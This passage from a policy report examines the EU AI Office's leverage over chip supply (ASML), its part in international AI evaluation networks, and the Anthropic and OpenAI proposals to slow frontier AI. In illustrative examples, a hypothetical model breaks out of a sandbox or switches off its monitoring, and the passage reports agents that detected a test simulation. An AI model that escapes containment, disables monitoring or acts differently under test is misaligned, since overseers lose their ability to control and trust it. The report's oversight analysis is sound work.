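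Member states decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. They vote once on whether there is coercion and again, in a committee, on the response. The Netherlands alone therefore couldn't block restrictions on ASML.

The instrument fits threats against the AI Office's work quite well. When Trump promised tariffs in July 2026 and said that the EU's fines on American companies would be reversed, he came close to the legal definition of coercion. But the instrument would not have covered the June order on Anthropic's models unless the EU could show that the US government meant to force a European decision. The EU also couldn't use the instrument to slow AI development for safety reasons, because a company that trains a dangerous model isn't coercing anyone.

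Even in a clear case of coercion, the Commission would probably not choose to ban ASML's exports. Its response must not exceed the injury to the EU, and it has to prefer effective measures that do the least harm to Europe. Houthoff's *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument* also predicts that the EU will rely less on broad export bans under this instrument if it has a faster option. For example, the EU used another regulation to adopt tariffs and export restrictions against the United States, then suspended them as part of the 2025 trade framework.

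### How quickly a refusal would work

If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had. ASML makes around 70 a year, according to Dylan. Suppose factories had 300 when deliveries stopped in January 2027. After one year they would have 19% fewer machines than if deliveries had continued, after two years 32% fewer, and after four years 48% fewer. The effect on AI would come even later, because a new machine takes months to install and its chips then have to reach a data centre.

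Refusing to service machines would work faster. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that output quality in Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. TSMC's engineers might keep their machines running longer, though its EUV machines are more complicated than the DUV machines used in China.

Neither measure would affect chips already in data centres, and developers could use those chips more efficiently. Negele and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms has improved about threefold a year. If that rate continued, a developer with a fixed number of chips could do in January 2029 what would have taken nine times as many chips in January 2027.

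A refusal would therefore come too late if dangerous capabilities were only a year or two away, but it could make more difference over a decade. Negele and colleagues think it plausible that AI will match people at most cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. A refusal in 2027 might delay such a system if it were otherwise due in 2035, but would barely affect one due in 2028.

A halt could also concentrate power further. Companies that already owned most of the chips would keep them, and newcomers would struggle to get any. The owners might take computing power away from ordinary customers to train their next models, which could speed up the most dangerous work for a while.

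Threatening a refusal could have a quicker effect, because chipmakers plan factories years ahead. According to *ASML Aktie*, ASML expects its planned production for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand. A credible threat to delay deliveries could therefore worry Nvidia's investors long before any factory ran short of machines. But a long warning gives buyers time to stockpile any machines they can get. As the rules on DUV machines tightened, China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

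### American parts and American law

ASML depends on the United States for more than the light source. Dylan points out that the company makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, runs its largest research base outside Europe in Connecticut, and relies on American companies for chips and design software.

The American government can therefore use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which controls foreign goods made with American technology or software. The rule lets it block a sale by ASML, but it can't force the Dutch government to approve one. If the Dutch government refused to let ASML supply TSMC, the United States would have to retaliate in some other way. It could stop sending light sources to ASML, which would also harm American chip designers, or it could target European trade, cloud services or defence. Dylan calls this kind of conflict "mutually assured destruction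 at best".

Congress may soon reduce Dutch control further. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would ban ASML from selling most of its advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers or servicing those machines for them. According to Casteels, the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days (eight months, according to Hindustan Times) to adopt similar rules. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to any machine with even one American component.

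Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared the bill in early December for inclusion in the annual defence package. It isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "we will not simply be told what to do", according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. If the bill passes, he plans to ask the Trump administration not to enforce it, and the Netherlands and the EU will consider whether countermeasures are needed.

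### What the Dutch got from Washington

The United States and the Netherlands have already tested how much influence ASML gives the Dutch. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of 11 types of American chip-making equipment and urged its allies to do the same. The US and Dutch governments agreed in January 2023 to limit sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines to China, and the Dutch rules took effect that September.

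Dutch licences still let ASML ship machines to China for several months. According to reports cited by Dylan, ASML sent 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. That October, the United States also claimed authority over some older models. The Dutch government revoked licences for the best machines in January 2024. In September it aligned its rules on the older models with the American ones, so ASML again applied to The Hague for licences to export those models.

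The delay and the continued sales were less of a concession by Washington to the Dutch than they appear, according to former American and Dutch officials who spoke to Dylan. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Americans objected once they learned how many machines ASML was shipping. The United States could have used its Foreign Direct Product Rule from the start, and one former official called it a "pistol on the table". The Biden administration held back mainly to preserve its alliances, and none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

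Former officials have some reason to deny that they were afraid of a smaller ally. The Netherlands never threatened to withhold machines from American companies or their suppliers, so the negotiations don't show what would happen if it did. But the negotiations are good evidence that having an essential company doesn't automatically give a country much influence. The Trump administration has also put less value on alliances, which were the main reason for American restraint.

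Dylan concludes that a smaller power can use its control of a supply as leverage only if the larger power cannot replace that supply, would lose more than the smaller one if it stopped, and cannot force the smaller one to back down by retaliating. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably fails the other two by itself, because a long halt could ruin ASML and the country relies on the United States for security and technology. The EU as a whole could hold out for longer.

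### What it would cost Europe

Less than 1% of ASML's revenue came from Europe in 2025, according to its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet. Halting all sales outside Europe would therefore remove almost all of its revenue, which it expects to reach €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. Halting only EUV sales would cost it less, because it also earns money from DUV machines and servicing. Either would hurt ASML's suppliers, which received €16 billion from it in 2024 and are mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

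Banning sales only to China would put about €9 billion a year at risk. ASML could probably sell some of those machines to other customers, since demand exceeds what it can build. But those machines would then make chips elsewhere, so the ban would mostly shift computing power from China to countries such as the United States rather than slow AI worldwide. That could help keep military technology from China, but it wouldn't stop an American developer from losing control of a model.

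China has threatened to retaliate over the MATCH Act and could do the same over a European ban. A ban could also speed up the growth of Chinese competitors, whose share of chip-making tool sales in China has grown from under 10% in 2021 to over 25% in 2026. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a local company would hire its staff there and take the machines apart.

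Some people doubt that China could develop its own chip-making technology much faster, since self-sufficiency in chips is already one of its main goals. But ASML's sales in China help pay for the research that keeps the company ahead. If a Chinese company eventually built its own EUV machine, Europe would lose its influence over who can make advanced chips, and the new supplier might sell its machines without any safety conditions.

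### Can 27 governments act together?

ECFR expects that some governments may not want to use lithography as leverage because the Netherlands would bear so much of the cost. Other governments could offer to compensate ASML and its suppliers, but they would have to agree on the money as well as the policy. Enforcement of export controls is also uneven. Negele and colleagues cite the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which banned surveillance tools still received export licences.

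Europe has so far been cautious even when its own access to technology was at stake. The Biden administration's short-lived caps on chip exports covered 18 member states, yet ECFR calls the EU's reaction muted. After a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on export controls and not impose them on each other. During the meeting, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, drawing on Politico, he asked the ministers to handle the MATCH Act discreetly to avoid provoking Washington.

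IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports criticism that the Dutch government doesn't use the influence ASML gives it. A modest demand would be more believable than a threat to halt AI development. For example, the Netherlands could cooperate on controls against China if Washington promises to notify Europe before cutting off a model and to exempt European regulators from the cutoff so that they can keep testing it. Such an agreement would directly help the AI Office and wouldn't require ASML to stop any deliveries.

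## What part can the AI Office play in international agreements?

A developer in California or Shenzhen can train a model, use it to build its successor and never sell either in Europe. The AI Office would then have little or no authority over the model, as the dispute about OpenAI's internal prototype shows. But if the model copied itself out of the company's data centre, it could reach a computer in Frankfurt as easily as one in Texas. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) concludes that national rules alone can't deal with such risks, and warns that differences between countries' rules give companies a reason to work wherever the rules are weakest.

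A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If one developer paused for a year to solve a safety problem, several others would probably have an equally capable model by the time it resumed. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). An international agreement could reduce that disadvantage, but only if each party could check that the others were complying.

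### A network of ten members

The Office represents the EU in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's new name and the UK's new role as its coordinator.

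The network compares methods and writes non-binding guidance. For the network's first meeting, the Office worked with the UK on a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to the European Commission. By February 2026, members had agreed that evaluators should define their purpose before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows that members had not agreed on what information evaluators should share or how flexible a report template should be.

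The members completed their first guide to best practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul later that year. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as advice for outside evaluators. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards.

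### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried a common approach on one of Meta's Llama models. The second, in February 2025, covered ten languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third test in full.

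The UK institute led the cybersecurity part, and the AI Office and Australia also ran the tests. They gave two open models 40 hacking exercises from Cybench and 79 from the easier Intercode. Each model had ten attempts at each exercise, or 1,190 in all. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, such as the amount of text a model could use or the randomness of its answers.

Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling one model's text allowance barely helped, even though the model had used up its allowance in about 81% of the Cybench attempts it failed.

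The results of repeated attempts are more useful to a regulator. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises on some attempts and failed them on others. Suppose Heron, the invented coding model, has a 20% chance of breaking out of a sandbox each time it tries. A company that tests it once has an 80% chance of seeing no escape, but with ten attempts that chance falls to about 11%. Seah and colleagues found that five attempts were enough for a fairly stable overall success rate, but detecting rare behaviour would take many more. The Office can ask every developer how many attempts a reassuring result is based on.

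Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a password among the messages an agent had to post. Human reviewers passed one agent on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. The failure rates overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly.

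AI models used as judges gave different verdicts from the human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. The AI Office may need AI to read test logs, and it could face the same problem. In at least seven of the English runs, an agent seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

Neither of the last two exercises tested whether a model would resist shutdown or hide its actions from its overseers, though hacking skill would help a model escape. The network also chose to focus on improving its methods, so the results are of little use for judging which models are dangerous.

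The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) credits the Office with "deep technical expertise". But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded what each member did in all three joint testing exercises and found that the Office ran models in one, led none and designed no new tasks. Singapore and the UK had leading roles in all three. The published reports may leave out some work by members other than these two. Still, if the Office hopes to check compliance with an international agreement, it will have to design tests as well as run them.

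Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. Singapore and South Korea carried out a follow-up on their own, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

### Working with Britain, and keeping secrets

The UK AI Security Institute is the Office's most obvious partner. By March 2025, the institute had evaluated 16 models and the Office had evaluated none. In a brief that month, Thurnherr and colleagues wrote that the two could test models together after release, agree on who evaluates which model, and keep a common register of incidents. They recommended that the two work separately when a test requires sensitive company information.

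The register may be the most useful of these ideas for addressing loss of control. If Heron tried to escape during a test in London and again during one in Brussels, each team might dismiss the attempt it saw as a fluke unless it knew about the other attempt.

But the institute relies on companies to voluntarily give it access to their models, and the Commission can fine them. If OpenAI gave the institute early access and the findings then appeared in a Commission case, the company might refuse next time. The institute therefore has a good reason to keep some results from the Office, even if both are worried about the same model.

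The Office also has to be careful about what it shares. Model Reports contain trade secrets, and the AI Act limits what the Office can do with them. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail would also help an attacker. Anything the Office shared with the whole network would reach the US government, which has its own interest in what American companies tell the EU.

The Office could avoid some of these problems by sharing tests but not findings. If Heron switched off its monitoring in 3 of 200 runs, the Office could send the test to the British institute. The institute could then run it using its own access to Heron and get its own result without seeing a confidential document. A company could also agree to let the Office and the institute discuss their findings, which might save the company from answering the same questions twice.

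### What the Office could bring to an agreement

The Office's greatest asset is its legal right to examine models on the EU market. It also has a reporting format, the Model Report, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to use. *AI Preparedness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends promoting the Code of Practice as a global safety baseline. If Japan and Canada accepted the same Model Report, developers would have less paperwork and governments could compare conclusions. Governments would still need to agree on common limits, because the Code lets each company set its own.

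The Office has less experience to offer in checking companies' claims, since its formal powers are only four months old. CFG wants Europe to act as an international broker, building and offering tools for verifying agreements. These include ways to track chips, computing methods that confirm a result without revealing the data behind it, and logs that show whether anyone has altered them. An agreement to limit training would probably need all three, because inspectors would have to know what many thousands of chips were being used for. But lawmakers designed the Office's powers for examining models, and most of those chips are outside Europe.

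### Two proposals from the companies

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals, within hours of each other, to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He also called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. He wants to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

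Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. It wants the US Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI system if it were far beyond human understanding.

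OpenAI does not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further, calling for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds by combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root, used because there are three words, is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

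Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The AI Office could solve the comparison problem for models on the EU market by running each on the same unpublished text. It would have to calculate the score per letter, because models divide words in different ways. But two models with the same score could still differ greatly in ability if one had learned to reason better.

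### Which promises could the Office check?

| Promise or proposal | Could the Office check it with its present powers? |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments and outside testing | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Evaluators inside the company | Partly: it can demand employee-level access for an evaluation, but not a permanent place |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Partly: it can ask for records, but its authority over an unreleased model is disputed |
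| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Hardly, because it concerns research inside the company |
| A limit based on perplexity | Yes for models on the EU market, doubtful for internal ones |
| Safeguards that keep models easy to monitor | Partly: Model Reports cover this, but there is no agreed pass mark |

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November start date or will see the day training begins. The Office is better placed than most outsiders to check these dates. If Anthropic plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Office that training will pass the systemic-risk threshold, which would give the Office a rough date. The Office could also ask for the earlier schedule. Neither the notice nor the schedule would show whether Anthropic had used the six weeks to make its models safer.

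The 14-day wait is harder to check because alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. If an engineer used Heron to speed up a program that both trains models and tests their safety, Anthropic could classify the work as exempt or not. An evaluator inside the company could examine such cases as they arose.

Altman supported access for independent evaluators in September, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Companies have so far given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The same post warns that a company could formally comply with a reporting law without changing much. The Office can fine companies for misleading answers, which makes this riskier in Europe, but an accurate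 report can still avoid the difficult questions.

The Office cannot enforce the most important part of either proposal. Stopping a training run in the United States would require American law or a treaty the United States had accepted.

Limits could also affect who holds power. OpenAI argues that competition between developers keeps power from concentrating, and that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. But if the leading companies chose the measure and the safeguards, they could set requirements that only they could afford to meet. They would find this harder if a public authority calculated the scores itself.

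### Could middle powers act together?

CFG suggests that Europe work with "bridge powers", namely the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. All except India are already in the testing network. CFG also proposes a "CERN for AI", a jointly run laboratory with enough computing power to train advanced models and study their safety. The laboratory would give governments experts who don't depend on AI companies, but it would also add another frontier developer.

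Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) instead proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool money, industrial data and public purchasing so that they don't become subordinate to American or Chinese suppliers. It concentrates on AI for critical services such as hospitals, railways and power grids, and doesn't propose limits on advanced AI. The plan would therefore do more to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers than to prevent loss of control. But governments that bought AI together could also demand the same safety evidence from every seller.

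The weakness of such a coalition is that it wouldn't include the companies most likely to build a dangerous model. Brookings reports that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. The EU hopes to raise €30 billion in public and private money over several years for large AI computing centres. According to South Korean government figures, the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight.

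The coalition could give developers a financial reason to accept outside testing, since any that refused would risk losing customers in several rich countries at once. It still couldn't guarantee that nobody would build such a model.

### Why Washington and Beijing could refuse

Neither the United States nor China has to give the AI Office a role. The United States belongs to the testing network but did not take part in the third joint test. Brookings expects the United States to resist even a modest coalition of middle powers, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences.

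In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains that the EU had joined in June. The draft said signatories couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. The letter's immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but American officials could use the same argument against a European-led body for inspecting AI companies.

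China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, so it has its own forum and can pursue international cooperation on AI without the EU. The EU also belongs to Pax Silica, an American supply-chain pact, which makes it less convincing as a neutral broker. A Chinese developer would probably hesitate to show its model's weights to an office that can have it fined and that belongs to a member of that pact.

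In his plan, Amodei treats China mainly as a rival to hold back, and he supports three American bills for that purpose, including the MATCH Act on chip-making equipment. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If American companies and their government would accept a pause on those terms, the lack of reliable verification is a major obstacle that Europe could help remove. Otherwise, better inspections wouldn't produce an agreement.

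In one of CFG's scenarios, a serious AI accident or strong evidence of catastrophic risk pushes governments to negotiate safety standards and possibly pauses. The United States and China might then want outside inspectors because they wouldn't trust each other. They would probably insist on a new body that both could influence, but it would need tests, a reporting format and people with experience examining frontier models. The Office could supply some of these, especially if it had already published its methods in enough detail for American and Chinese scientists to repeat them.
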